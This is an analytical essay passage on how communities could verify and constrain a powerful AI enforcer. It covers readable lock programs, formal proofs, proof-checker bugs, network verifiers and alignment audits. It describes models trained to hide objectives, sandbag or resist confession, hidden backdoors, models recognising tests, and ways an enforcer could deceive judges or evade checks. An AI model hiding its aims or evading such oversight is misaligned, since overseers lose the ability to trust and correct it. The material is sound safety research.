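A readable enforcer might also build a new AI that nobody can read. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems for agents that are part of the world they act in, treats this as a case of the more general problem of how an agent can get its future selves and the machines it builds to serve its present goals. The problem is harder when the successor is more intelligent than its builder.

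*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, analyses the problem for agents that act only on proofs. Suppose an enforcer acts only if it can prove that the action will keep the peace, and it is about to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. It can't examine all the successor's future actions beforehand, so it needs a general guarantee that whenever the successor proves an action will keep the peace, the action really will.

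To give that guarantee, the enforcer would have to prove that its own axioms never lead to a false conclusion of this kind. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for conclusions it can already prove directly. So an enforcer may trust its axioms in practice and still be unable to approve a successor that reasons from them.

The enforcer could approve a successor with weaker axioms, because a stronger system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is sound. But that successor could approve only an even weaker one, and after enough generations the enforcer could not prove anything useful. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which summarises the work, calls this difficulty the Löbian obstacle, its usual name.

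*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions that avoid the decline. In both, each agent in an endless line can justify switching on the next, and the agents' reasoning power never falls below a level fixed at the start. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the rules for reasoning about knowledge and belief so that an agent can reflect on its own judgement without contradiction. Neither approach has produced a working AI that approves its successors this way.

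The obstacle may matter less than it seems. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects that modern AI learns from statistics, and that a proof about the outside world is no more reliable than the probabilities it assumes. The communities also have an easier task than the enforcer, because they can use stronger axioms and don't have to endorse every judgement its successor might make. They could ask for a proof of one narrow promise, for instance that the successor never opens a weapons store without an order they have approved. *Paradoxes of rational agency* mentions another simple precaution, restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite.

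An AI that doesn't reason by proof would have to test its successors. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss how an institution of AI systems could do this in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*. Testers at least as capable as the system they test can spot any clue that would give the test away, and can recognise a harmful action. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore suggests making each new system only slightly stronger than the last, and having many of the older systems, with more computing power in total, check its decisions.

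The authors suggest supervising the system whenever it receives an input that it could recognise but testers can't produce. They also hope that testers could use tools for reading a network's internals to change what it believes, and so see how it acts when it is convinced that nobody is testing it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman guess that a human-level AI might come to understand 50,000 of a network's weights in 50 days. At that rate, a million copies would need almost three years to read a whole network with a trillion weights. Finnveden et al. estimate that this could cost within a factor of a hundred or so of what it cost to train the network, but stress that the numbers are made up.

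Small risks add up over a long line of successors. If each replacement keeps the enforcer's promises with probability 0.999, the chance that all of the first 50 do so is about 95 per cent. A community that would lose 1,000 by being exploited needs that chance to be 99.8 per cent, so each replacement could have at most about one chance in 25,000 of going wrong. Because the community is weaker than the enforcer, it would have to rely on the enforcer's older versions to test each replacement.

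### A small program in front of an opaque mind

Communities may not have to read the enforcer's mind. One proposal from online debates about bargaining between AIs would have each AI send a small negotiator program to act for it. The negotiators would read each other inside a closed system that releases only their verdict. The AIs would have good reason to send negotiators that are easy to understand, while their own minds stayed private and unreadable. Human groups could send negotiators too.

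A critic replied that an AI could send a negotiator that knew nothing about the AI's real goals, collect the concessions the negotiator won, and then break the agreement. The proposal's defender treated obeying the verdict as a separate problem. For an enforcer, it is the main problem, and a natural solution is to give the readable program physical control of the weapons.

For example, a short program could control the lock on each weapons store and open it only for an order that

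1. names a community and a published rule,
2. carries the signatures of at least five of seven judges who find that the community broke the rule, and
3. asks for no more force than the published limit for that offence.

The enforcer's trained network could still look for violations, plan operations and ask the judges for permission. It wouldn't matter if the network were too complicated for anyone to understand, because it couldn't open the locks. The program might be only a few dozen lines long, so a community's own engineers could read it in an afternoon. Its behaviour wouldn't drift, because it doesn't learn.

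Leskelä discusses several simple mechanisms of this kind. The Soviet Union apparently built a system that could launch a nuclear counterattack on the evidence of sensors, with very little human involvement. Companies make costly investments that they can't reverse, and armies mobilise troops who would be expensive to recall. Each makes a future action more believable because outsiders can see how little choice remains. (The Soviet Union told hardly any outsiders about its system, so it gave up much of this benefit.)

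An owner can also hand a decision to someone with different incentives. If a manager's job is to keep the company in a market regardless of profit, rivals have more reason to believe that the company will fight them. Leskelä points out that this helps only if outsiders understand the delegate better than the owner. So an enforcer would gain nothing by appointing another large network to control its weapons.

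She doubts that simple mechanisms work well in complicated situations, because they can't adapt to the unexpected. Nuclear warning systems, for example, have nearly caused disaster because of unusual weather. She also thinks simple mechanisms suit destructive threats better than detailed agreements. The program above partly escapes this criticism because it enforces a simple promise, that the weapons stay locked unless certain conditions hold. But it prevents only harm that requires opening a lock. An enforcer that also ran the power grid could ruin a community without using the weapons.

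A community that relies on such a program has to trust both the mechanism and its context. The mechanism is the program and the lock, and it works if the lock opens only under the stated conditions. The context is everything else that gives those conditions their meaning, for example that all the heavy weapons are behind locks and that the judges are honest. Engineers can inspect and test the mechanism thoroughly, but trust in the context comes from knowing people and institutions, and it is rarely as secure. Two failures in the cryptocurrency business show how each can go wrong.

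### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain. Investors put money into the fund in 2016 and expected to vote on how to use the money. The fund had no managers who could steal it, and its terms stated that no other document could add to or change what the code provided.

A few months after the fund's creation, an attacker drained about $50 million from it. In simplified form, the fund's program handled a withdrawal by checking the investor's balance, sending the money, and then reducing the balance to zero. But the recipient could also be a program, and the attacker's program responded to each payment by requesting another withdrawal before the fund's program reduced the balance. Someone with a balance of 100 coins could therefore withdraw 100 again and again, because each check still showed a balance of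 100. Reducing the balance before sending the money would have prevented this.

Anyone could have read the faulty lines before investing, and a short program controlling an enforcer's locks could contain a similar mistake. Suppose it counted signatures without checking that they came from different judges. One corrupt judge could then sign five times and open every store. A mathematical proof that the program meets its specification could rule out such errors, as long as the specification required the signatures to come from different judges.

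The fund's rules stopped the attacker from spending the money for several weeks. In July 2016, most of the people running Ethereum overrode the code by switching to an altered version of the ledger that let investors reclaim the money. A minority rejected the change and kept the original ledger running as Ethereum Classic.

The rescue helped the investors, but it also showed that the program's rules held only as long as enough people were willing to leave them alone. A community should ask who could override the program on the enforcer's locks. If nobody can, a mistake like The DAO's could be permanent. If the enforcer can, the program wouldn't protect the community from it. If eight out of ten communities can do it together, they could override the program to harm a small and unpopular one.

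The communities could make it easier to close the locks than to open them. Any three communities might be able to keep a store shut for a month, while changing the program would require all ten to agree. This would protect against both theft and hasty changes, but a rule-breaker with two allies could delay its own punishment by a month. That delay would be tolerable for an illegal mine but not for a missile on a launch pad.

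### Terra

Terra's program ran as written, and its users still lost their money. Terra issued a digital coin, UST, designed to be worth exactly one dollar. To hold that price, Terra relied on the program rather than a reserve of dollars behind each coin. The program let anyone swap one UST for a dollar's worth of a second coin, LUNA, or the other way round. If UST fell to 98 cents, traders could buy one, swap it for a dollar's worth of LUNA, and sell that for a profit of 2 cents. Each of these swaps destroyed a UST, and the shrinking supply pushed its price back up.

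This works only while people want LUNA. The program created new LUNA for every swap, and it had to create more coins when their price was lower.

| Price of LUNA | New coins needed to redeem 1 billion UST |
|---|---|
| $80 | 12.5 million |
| $1 | 1 billion |
| $0.01 | 100 billion |

In May 2022 holders lost confidence in UST and rushed to swap it for newly created LUNA. The added supply lowered LUNA's price, so the next swaps created even more coins, which lowered the price further. The collapse wiped out about $45 billion in market value in less than a week. A proof that the code met its specification wouldn't have helped, because the code could meet it even if nobody wanted to buy LUNA.

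An enforcer's program could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it automatically fines a community 1,000 tonnes of grain for each missed payment into a common fund, and authorises seizures if the community doesn't hand the grain over. This penalty is mild in an ordinary year, but in a famine the community misses a payment because it is short of food. The fine leaves it with even less, so it misses the next payment too. The program could starve the community to death without breaking any rule, even though every community had read the code and agreed to it.

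A powerful enforcer could also create such conditions on purpose without tampering with the program, for example by diverting a river so that the harvest fails.

### Who decides whether a rule was broken

A short program can check signatures and compare numbers, but it can't tell whether a laboratory is making a vaccine or a weapon. The communities could restrict the program to violations that instruments can measure, such as a missile launch or a border crossing. This fits Schelling's advice to attach penalties to acts that everyone can see. However, the restriction would leave out the most important promises, such as those against exploitation, which no instrument measures.

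If the enforcer's own network made these judgements, the communities would again have to trust an AI they can't inspect. The network could declare an innocent community guilty, and the readable program would then unlock the weapons. So the program needs judges whom the enforcer doesn't control.

Suppose there are seven judges, each wrong one time in ten, and the program requires at least five of them to find a violation before it returns a guilty verdict. If the judges make their mistakes independently, they will condemn an innocent community about once in 5,700 cases and let a guilty one escape about once in 39. But if the enforcer bribes four of them, it needs a mistake from only one of the other three, and an innocent community then faces a 27 per cent chance of a guilty verdict. The enforcer can also deceive all seven at once, without bribes, if they all rely on images from its satellites.

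Human judges also grow old, and their successors may read the rules differently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose storing minds, human or artificial, which could avoid this problem. For each hard case, the institution would give several fresh copies the evidence in different orders to check whether they reached the same verdict. If they couldn't agree, the institution could choose an option that was clearly not catastrophic, even if it wasn't the best. For a suspicious laboratory, that might mean sealing the building until the judges knew more. The communities would have to choose who prepared the evidence, because an enforcer that wrote the summaries could strongly influence the verdict. If the stored judges were trained networks, the communities would also need reasons to trust them.

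Bad judges do less harm when the program limits what any verdict can authorise. It might allow the enforcer to close a laboratory or seize a weapon, but never to occupy a city. If this reduced the most a community could lose from 1,000 to 20, the community would need to be only 91.3 per cent sure of honest enforcement to accept the enforcer, instead of 99.8 per cent. A readable program could therefore be valuable even if it didn't make the enforcer more honest. But the limit holds only if every means of doing greater harm is locked, and the enforcer can't persuade or frighten people into unlocking any of them.

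## What can be proved about programs and trained networks

A limit on what an enforcer's verdicts can authorise protects people only if the program that applies the limit has no loopholes. Formal verification can rule out loopholes. Engineers write a precise specification of what the program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program meets it for every possible input. They have done this for programs thousands of lines long, but they can prove far less about trained networks.

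### Programs that come with a proof

In the 1990s the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code, a way for an operating system to safely run a program from a stranger. Whoever supplies the program also supplies a proof that it is safe. The method works in four steps.

1. The user publishes a safety policy, for example that the program never touches memory outside its own area.
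2. The supplier sends a program and a proof.
3. The user's computer reads the program and derives a formula from it. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
4. A small checker tests whether the proof establishes that formula.

The user doesn't have to trust the supplier or know how it found the proof. If someone alters the program before it arrives, the formula changes too. The old proof then either fails or shows that the altered program is also safe. Necula and Lee tried the method in 1996 on short programs that filter network traffic. Producing the proofs was the hard part, but checking one took only 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the program then ran at full speed with no further safety checks.

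This division of labour suits a weak community that faces a far more capable enforcer. For the locks on the weapons stores, the formula might state that whenever the program opens a store, at least five different judges have signed the order. If the program would accept five signatures from one judge, the formula is false, and no enforcer, however intelligent, can produce a valid proof of it. The community needs a checker that its own engineers can read. It also has to write the policy itself, and to build the tool that derives the formula or get it from someone it trusts. It does not have to test the enforcer by simulation, which would require running a mind much larger than its own.

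### What the proof of seL4 covers

The best-known large proof about a program concerns seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls which programs may use which parts of the computer. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its 8,700 lines of C code always behave as a more abstract description allows. Designing and writing the code had taken about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including work on tools that later projects could reuse. Testing had found 16 defects in the code, and trying to prove it correct exposed another 144.

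Later proofs showed that seL4 stops a program from changing or reading data without permission, and that the compiled machine code matches its C source code. An enforcer could use a system like this to keep its lock program separate from an opaque network on the same computer.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and 600 lines of assembly code all worked correctly. The later work no longer had to trust the compiler, but it still assumed that the hardware was correct. That assumption can fail. Coopersmith (2026), in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, a message to a security mailing list, points out that formal proofs gave no defence against Spectre and Meltdown, because processors did not behave as modelled. Those two flaws let a program work out secrets from side effects of techniques that processors use to run faster.

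A file-compression program written and verified in the Lean proof assistant had a similar gap. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that an AI agent ran the program 105 million times and found no memory errors in the verified application. The agent found two bugs, both outside the part the proofs covered.

Proofs are taking less effort to produce. Researchers recently verified xv6, a small teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of code, in 102 days. The work is only roughly comparable with the seL4 proof, because the two teams proved different things. The xv6 team also found an error in the formal processor description that their proof relied on.

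### Errors in the proof checkers

A proof checker can also accept a false proof because of a bug in its code. In 2026 Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search proof assistants for bugs and found seven ways to make one of them, Rocq (formerly Coq), accept a proof of a false statement. The mistakes were in Rocq's code, not in the logic it implements, and its developers fixed them. He found no such error in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks Lean proofs.

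Others soon did. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. It relied on a missing check in the kernel. According to the July release notes from Lean (2026), a malicious program could have used this bug to prove any statement.

The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs, because of an unrelated bug in nanoda. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, nanoda's author had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. An up-to-date version would therefore have rejected the proof.

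With two checkers, a user only has to assume that at least one of Lean and nanoda is correct. But the August release notes from Lean (2026) describe a false proof that both accepted because they shared a mistake. The developers believe that a third checker, lean4lean, did not have this mistake. It did have the July bug, though, because its authors had copied the design of the affected part from the official kernel.

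If three checkers each had a 1 per cent chance of accepting a given false proof, and their errors were independent, all three would accept it one time in a million. A hostile enforcer would have better odds, because it would search for a proof that passes all three. The communities could make this harder by choosing some of the checkers only after the enforcer has submitted its proof. The Kernel Arena, a public test of proof checkers run by Lean, lists 36 checkers and variants they could choose from, written in languages from Rust to COBOL. The official checker rejects all 97 invalid proofs in the test.

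Another remedy is to verify the checker itself. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2026) proved parts of a Lean checker correct, and the work exposed one bug that could have let a false proof through.

Experts disagree about how well people would catch flawed proofs that the checkers miss. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two practitioners, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof will pass Lean's recommended checks and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. Max expects one will. AI companies reward their models for proofs that pass the checker, and he argues that such training regularly produces models that cheat. Thomas replies that the exported proof is an inert file, which experts can examine in many ways without running any of the attacker's code.

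A community deciding whether to accept an enforcer could take months over this examination. But Thomas worries that a huge proof could hide a small trick, since an AI can easily write 100 million lines. Communities should therefore limit the length of the proofs they accept.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes cite a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 as evidence that nobody can verify an AI. It states that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property. (The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or none do.)

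No program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever open a weapons store without permission. Suppose an inspection program could. We could then take any program that never touches the locks and add a final instruction that opens a store without permission. The modified program would break the rule exactly when the original program finishes, so the inspector could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

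The theorem rules out any method that works on all programs, but a community only needs a proof about the program it is considering as its enforcer. Like DUPOC, the community can refuse any enforcer that comes without such a proof.

For many trained networks, the obstacle is time. A network that performs a fixed number of steps always finishes, so in principle someone could try every input. But there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible grey images of just 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades per pixel.

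### What network verifiers prove

Network verifiers are programs that try to prove claims about a network's output for many inputs at once. Suppose an enforcer's network labels a photograph of a lorry "no weapon". A verifier might try to prove that the label would stay the same if every pixel became slightly lighter or darker. This property is called robustness, and most work on verifying networks concerns it or a similar property.

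Many verifiers replace each input with a range of values and calculate a range for every later number in the network. These ranges always contain the true values but are often too wide. Suppose *x* can be anything from 0 to 1, and the network makes two copies of it and subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only ranges doesn't record that the copies are equal, so it reports an answer between −1 and 1. If it divides the range of *x* into four equal parts and treats each separately, it narrows the answer to between −¼ and ¼.

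Verifiers can also divide the problem into cases according to what the network's units do. A common unit, the ReLU, passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. If the verifier can't rule out either case for 100 units, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. Good verifiers eliminate most of them in large groups. But Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

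*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest contest between these tools. The table shows some of the networks used to test the 13 tools.

| Network's task | Number of weights | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying images with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
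| Classifying images into 100 kinds | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Classifying larger photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 |

These are the sizes of the networks set as problems, not necessarily of those the tools could prove things about. The contest included only 18 questions about the largest network, and some of them allowed changes to only a single pixel. The transformers are closer in design to today's language models, but their designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. The transformers classified only about 60 per cent of images correctly. An enforcer with a trillion weights would be more than ten million times larger than these transformers.

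The questions about aircraft are more like the promises a community wants. One well-known example is that the network never advises that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A verifier can cover all such situations because each is described by only five numbers, which are too few to describe a dispute about a suspicious laboratory.

The contest's new specification language can refer to several networks at once. This could eventually help with the persistence question, because a community could ask whether an updated network's outputs ever differ from the old one's by more than an agreed amount.

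The tools can be wrong, too. A correct answer in the contest earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Ladner and colleagues note that many methods assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. A proof could therefore hold for the mathematical network but fail for the one that runs, if an input is very close to the boundary between two answers.

### How an explanation can shorten a proof

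Understanding how a network works can reduce the number of cases a proof has to cover. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on very small transformers trained to output the largest of a few numbers. If each input has four numbers and each number has 64 possible values, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. The simplest proof runs the network on all of them. This gives the exact accuracy, but each number added to the input multiplies the work by 64.

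Each network had a single attention layer, which combines the numbers' contributions in a weighted average. The networks had learned to give larger numbers more weight and to copy the number with the most weight to the output. In outline, the proof works because a mixture of smaller numbers, once averaged, can't distort the output more than the worst of them would if it filled all their places. The proof therefore has to cover only the largest number, the last number (which helps set the weights) and one other, which makes at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations.

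The researchers compared 102 strategies for proving a minimum accuracy, using networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs generally established a lower minimum because they ignored more detail and had to assume the worst about what they ignored. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful explanation of the network established a higher minimum.

A community could use this to test a developer's claim to understand an enforcer. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a program takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's performance. A wrong explanation makes the guarantee weaker, but not false. So, as with proof-carrying code, the community doesn't have to trust whoever supplied the explanation.

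The main obstacle was what the researchers call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never matches the weights exactly, and the leftover differences look like noise. If 100 of these differences each push the answer up or down by 1 at random, they mostly cancel and the total is usually around 10, but a proof has to allow for the worst case of 100. In a deep network, later layers can magnify the errors from earlier ones, and the guarantee soon becomes useless. The networks in this study had only one layer and lacked some standard components of larger transformers.

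Average accuracy is also the wrong thing to guarantee for an enforcer, because a rare betrayal would hardly lower it. A community would need a proof that the enforcer never takes certain actions.

Later researchers found useful guarantees for networks that had learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, and related operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) says the main difficulty with larger models is writing the proofs, which people have so far done by hand. It suggests starting from crosscoders, tools that describe several layers of a network with one shared list of features.

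In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove narrower claims. Researchers usually explain what a network did with one input. This method checks whether part of the explanation, such as which items received the most attention, holds for every input within a certain distance of the original. It could show that the explanation of a verdict didn't depend on a trivial detail of the evidence, but it wouldn't cover a different kind of case.

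Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for estimates that treat the leftover errors as typical noise instead of assuming the worst. That seems reasonable if the developer is honest, but a dishonest developer could hide a betrayal in the part of the network that nobody has explained.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a network can hide behaviour in it that no efficient inspector can find. This result is about dishonest trainers and gives no reason to think that honestly trained networks contain such behaviour, so communities that supervise the training together could avoid much of the danger. Accepting only networks proved to have no hidden behaviour would also protect them, but nobody can yet prove this of a large network, so they would have to reject honestly trained ones too.

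### The dispute over provably safe AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only way to guarantee that people control AGI. Under their plan, an AI would learn a skill in the usual way. Other AI systems would then extract what it had learned into ordinary code and prove that the code meets human requirements. People could use the code even if they distrusted every AI involved, because they would check the proof themselves. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a broader framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It combines a model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that uses the model to check whether the AI meets the specification. The guarantee could be a limit on the probability of harm.

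Progress since then supports their expectation that AI would make proofs easier to produce. The company Logical Intelligence reports that its AI prover, Aleph, solved 99.4 per cent of PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems. Over two months, Claude did most of the work on the tool that came second in the 2026 network verification contest. But nobody has carried out the extraction step on a large network.

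In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs concern symbols, while the danger comes from what AI systems do in the physical world. To prove that a DNA sequence can't hurt anyone, for instance, researchers would need a far more accurate model of the human body than biology can provide, as well as detailed knowledge of the present state of the world. He thinks adequate models for most of the threats people worry about are unlikely to exist in time.

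The supporters can reply that many safeguards don't need such a model. A machine that makes DNA could refuse every order without a valid licence, and engineers could prove that it does so without knowing what any sequence would do to a person. Similarly, proving that one of the enforcer's stores opens only for a properly signed order requires a model of the lock and its computer, whereas proving that the communities will be safe would require a model of the communities. Dickson's objection seems right about promises of safety and much weaker against promises about how a lock behaves, though the store would still need guards to stop someone from cutting through its wall.

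### Can fair enforcement be specified?

The communities want an enforcer that applies the rules fairly, and they would have to say precisely what that means before anyone could prove it. Part of it is easy to state. If two communities swap places in the evidence, they should also swap places in the verdict. Let *e* be the evidence, *V*(*e*) the verdict and π the operation that swaps the two names. The requirement is then

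*V*(π(*e*)) = π(*V*(*e*)) for all *e*.

An enforcer that convicts everyone or nobody meets this requirement, so the specification must also define which evidence justifies a conviction. An enforcer could also meet the requirement while persecuting one community by identifying its members by another trait, such as closing their shops on Saturdays. A ban on carrying blades treats every name alike but falls hardest on a community whose religion requires a ceremonial dagger. The communities disagree on questions like whether this ban is unfair.

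Some reasonable requirements also conflict. Suppose an enforcer's network flags 90 per cent of the laboratories that make weapons and 10 per cent of those that don't, in each of two communities with different numbers of offenders.

| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Laboratories making weapons | 100 | 10 |
| Guilty laboratories flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Innocent laboratories flagged | 90 | 99 |
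| Chance that a flagged laboratory is guilty | 50% | 8% |

The network makes errors at the same rates in both communities, but a flagged laboratory in Community B is much more likely to be innocent than one in the other community. To make a flag equally reliable in both places, the enforcer would have to use different error rates. Statisticians have proved that, in general, no imperfect test can meet both standards of fairness, equal error rates and equally reliable flags, when the communities offend at different rates. The communities have to choose which standard they want, and a proof can then show that an enforcer meets it.

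A specification for the enforcer's software is also limited to information the software receives. "Punish only the guilty" has to become something like "punish only when five judges have signed a finding of guilt", so software proved to meet the specification could still punish an innocent person if the judges were deceived.

Prohibitions are easier to specify than fairness. The communities could require that the enforcer never open a store without the signatures, never use more than the published amount of force, and never change the lock program without everyone's consent. An enforcer that obeyed all three prohibitions could still be biased in how it searched and whom it accused. But it would have much less power to turn that bias into conquest if the locks covered every dangerous weapon.

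Each community could write its own list of prohibitions and accept only an enforcer that came with a proof that it would obey them all. If one list gave inspectors the right to enter any building and another forbade them to enter a temple, software could detect the contradiction before anyone built the enforcer, and the two communities would then have to negotiate over access to temples.

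## Auditing trained networks for hidden aims

Nobody can yet prove that a large trained network will keep its promises, but communities that have its weights can look for evidence that it won't. They can do what researchers call an alignment audit, which involves questioning copies of the network, searching the data its developers trained it on, and examining the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. An audit might uncover an enforcer's plan to seize a neighbour's mines. If it finds nothing, either the enforcer is honest or the auditors missed something, so the value of a clean result depends on how often audits find hidden aims when they exist.

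### Looking inside a network

A language model turns each word or piece of a word it reads into a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer of the network updates the lists. A single activation rarely means anything, so researchers use interpretability tools to look for patterns across many of them.

One such tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that learns to describe activations as combinations of a few patterns, called features, drawn from a large set. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts in which it is most active. Suppose one feature is active mainly in passages about bribery. If it is also active while an enforcer writes a routine report on a laboratory, inspectors have reason to look more closely.

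The bribery feature might be active only because a document in the case mentions a bribe. To find out whether it affects the verdict, inspectors can calculate how much a small change in the feature would change the network's answer. They can also remove the feature, or strengthen it (which researchers call steering), and run the network again. If removing it changes the report from "no violation" to "violation", the feature was influencing the verdict.

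Gurnee and colleagues introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens in July 2026, in Transformer Circuits Thread's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It lists the words that a pattern of activations makes a network more likely to say, now or later. For each layer, they measured how small changes in the activations affect the network's final layer, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J*. For activations *h*, the lens gives every word in the vocabulary a score:

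scores = softmax(*W* × norm(*Jh*)).

Here *W* is the network's own matrix for turning its final activations into words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns them into probabilities.

The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect. The lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. It also showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model prone to writing malicious code. In some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. Removing those patterns sometimes brought out previously unseen malicious behaviour. This could help communities test an enforcer that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested.

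Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or word piece, and most of a network's features lie outside the part it covers. Models' written reasoning is also incomplete. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2026 that models sometimes state a hidden goal outright in their reasoning, but that strategic thoughts can also appear only in the activations.

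### The first auditing games

To measure how well audits work, researchers need networks whose hidden aims they already know. Samuel Marks and colleagues made one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

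Features from a sparse autoencoder helped reveal the objective. The study also introduced a method that needs no access to the network's internals. Auditors have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because a model that has learned to conceal information as an assistant may reveal it when writing in another role.

All four teams studied the same dishonest model, so the result can't show how often auditors would wrongly accuse an honest one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) therefore included honest models as well as models that sandbagged, or performed below their real ability. To confirm that each sandbagging model was holding back, the researchers required it to do at least 10 percentage points better on some task when it received a password. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, auditors who could only send prompts and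 read replies failed to identify the sandbagging models. An enforcer that sandbagged could be especially dangerous, because communities might believe they were strong enough to remove it.

People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that can replay the Marks game many times from the same starting point. It could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. A single investigator found the objective in 13 per cent of runs, often failing because it stuck to an early guess. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Both the interpretability tools and the training-data search were essential to finding the objective. These figures may be too favourable, because Anthropic had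 also used this game while developing the investigator.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench tests auditing methods on a wider range of hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, to have one of 14, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained half the models on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The combinations of behaviour and training methods produced 56 models.

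An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus messages the model writes as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus answers whose opening words the auditor chooses | 51.6% |
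| Chat, plus summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used another AI model to write many varied prompts. Without that help, they did no better than chat alone, partly because the investigator seldom used them well. Steering models towards honesty lowered the success rate because it often made them confess to things they hadn't done, which sent the investigator after false leads.

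The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. Interpretability tools raised the rate on the easiest group from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

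Interpretability tools helped a lot in some cases. One group of models became sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. In the easiest version, the investigator noticed this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. But none of these tools helped with models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Having these models write the user's messages exposed the bias, because the users they invented claimed to work at Anthropic. The same method might expose an enforcer that secretly favoured its makers' community.

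The investigator was a fairly small model, and a better one might make more use of the same tools. For example, when the investigator used a sparse autoencoder on a model that cheated on programming tests, it found features related to programming competitions, but asked general questions about puzzles instead of checking for cheating.

### What to believe after a clean audit

Suppose a community thinks an enforcer is as likely to be honest as dishonest. An audit catches a dishonest enforcer with probability *d* and never flags an honest one. Out of 200 such enforcers, all 100 honest ones would pass, along with 100(1 − *d*) of the dishonest ones. After a clean result, the community's belief that its enforcer is honest should therefore be

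100/(100 + 100(1 − *d*)) = 1/(2 − *d*).

If *d* is 0.9, ten dishonest enforcers pass with the 100 honest ones, and the belief is 0.909. This is just short of the 0.913 the community needs if exploitation would cost it 20. In general, a community that starts from an even chance can accept only if

*d* > (*L* − 1)/(*L* + 1),

which is 90.5 per cent when *L* is 20 and 99.8 per cent when *L* is 1,000.

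The next table shows what a clean result would be worth if *d* were equal to the success rates in the experiments.

| Audit | Hidden aims found | Belief in honesty after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks game, one AI investigator | 13% | 0.53 |
| Marks game, pooled AI investigators | 42% | 0.63 |
| Marks game, human teams | 75% | 0.80 |
| AuditBench, hardest models, average of all tools | 22% | 0.56 |
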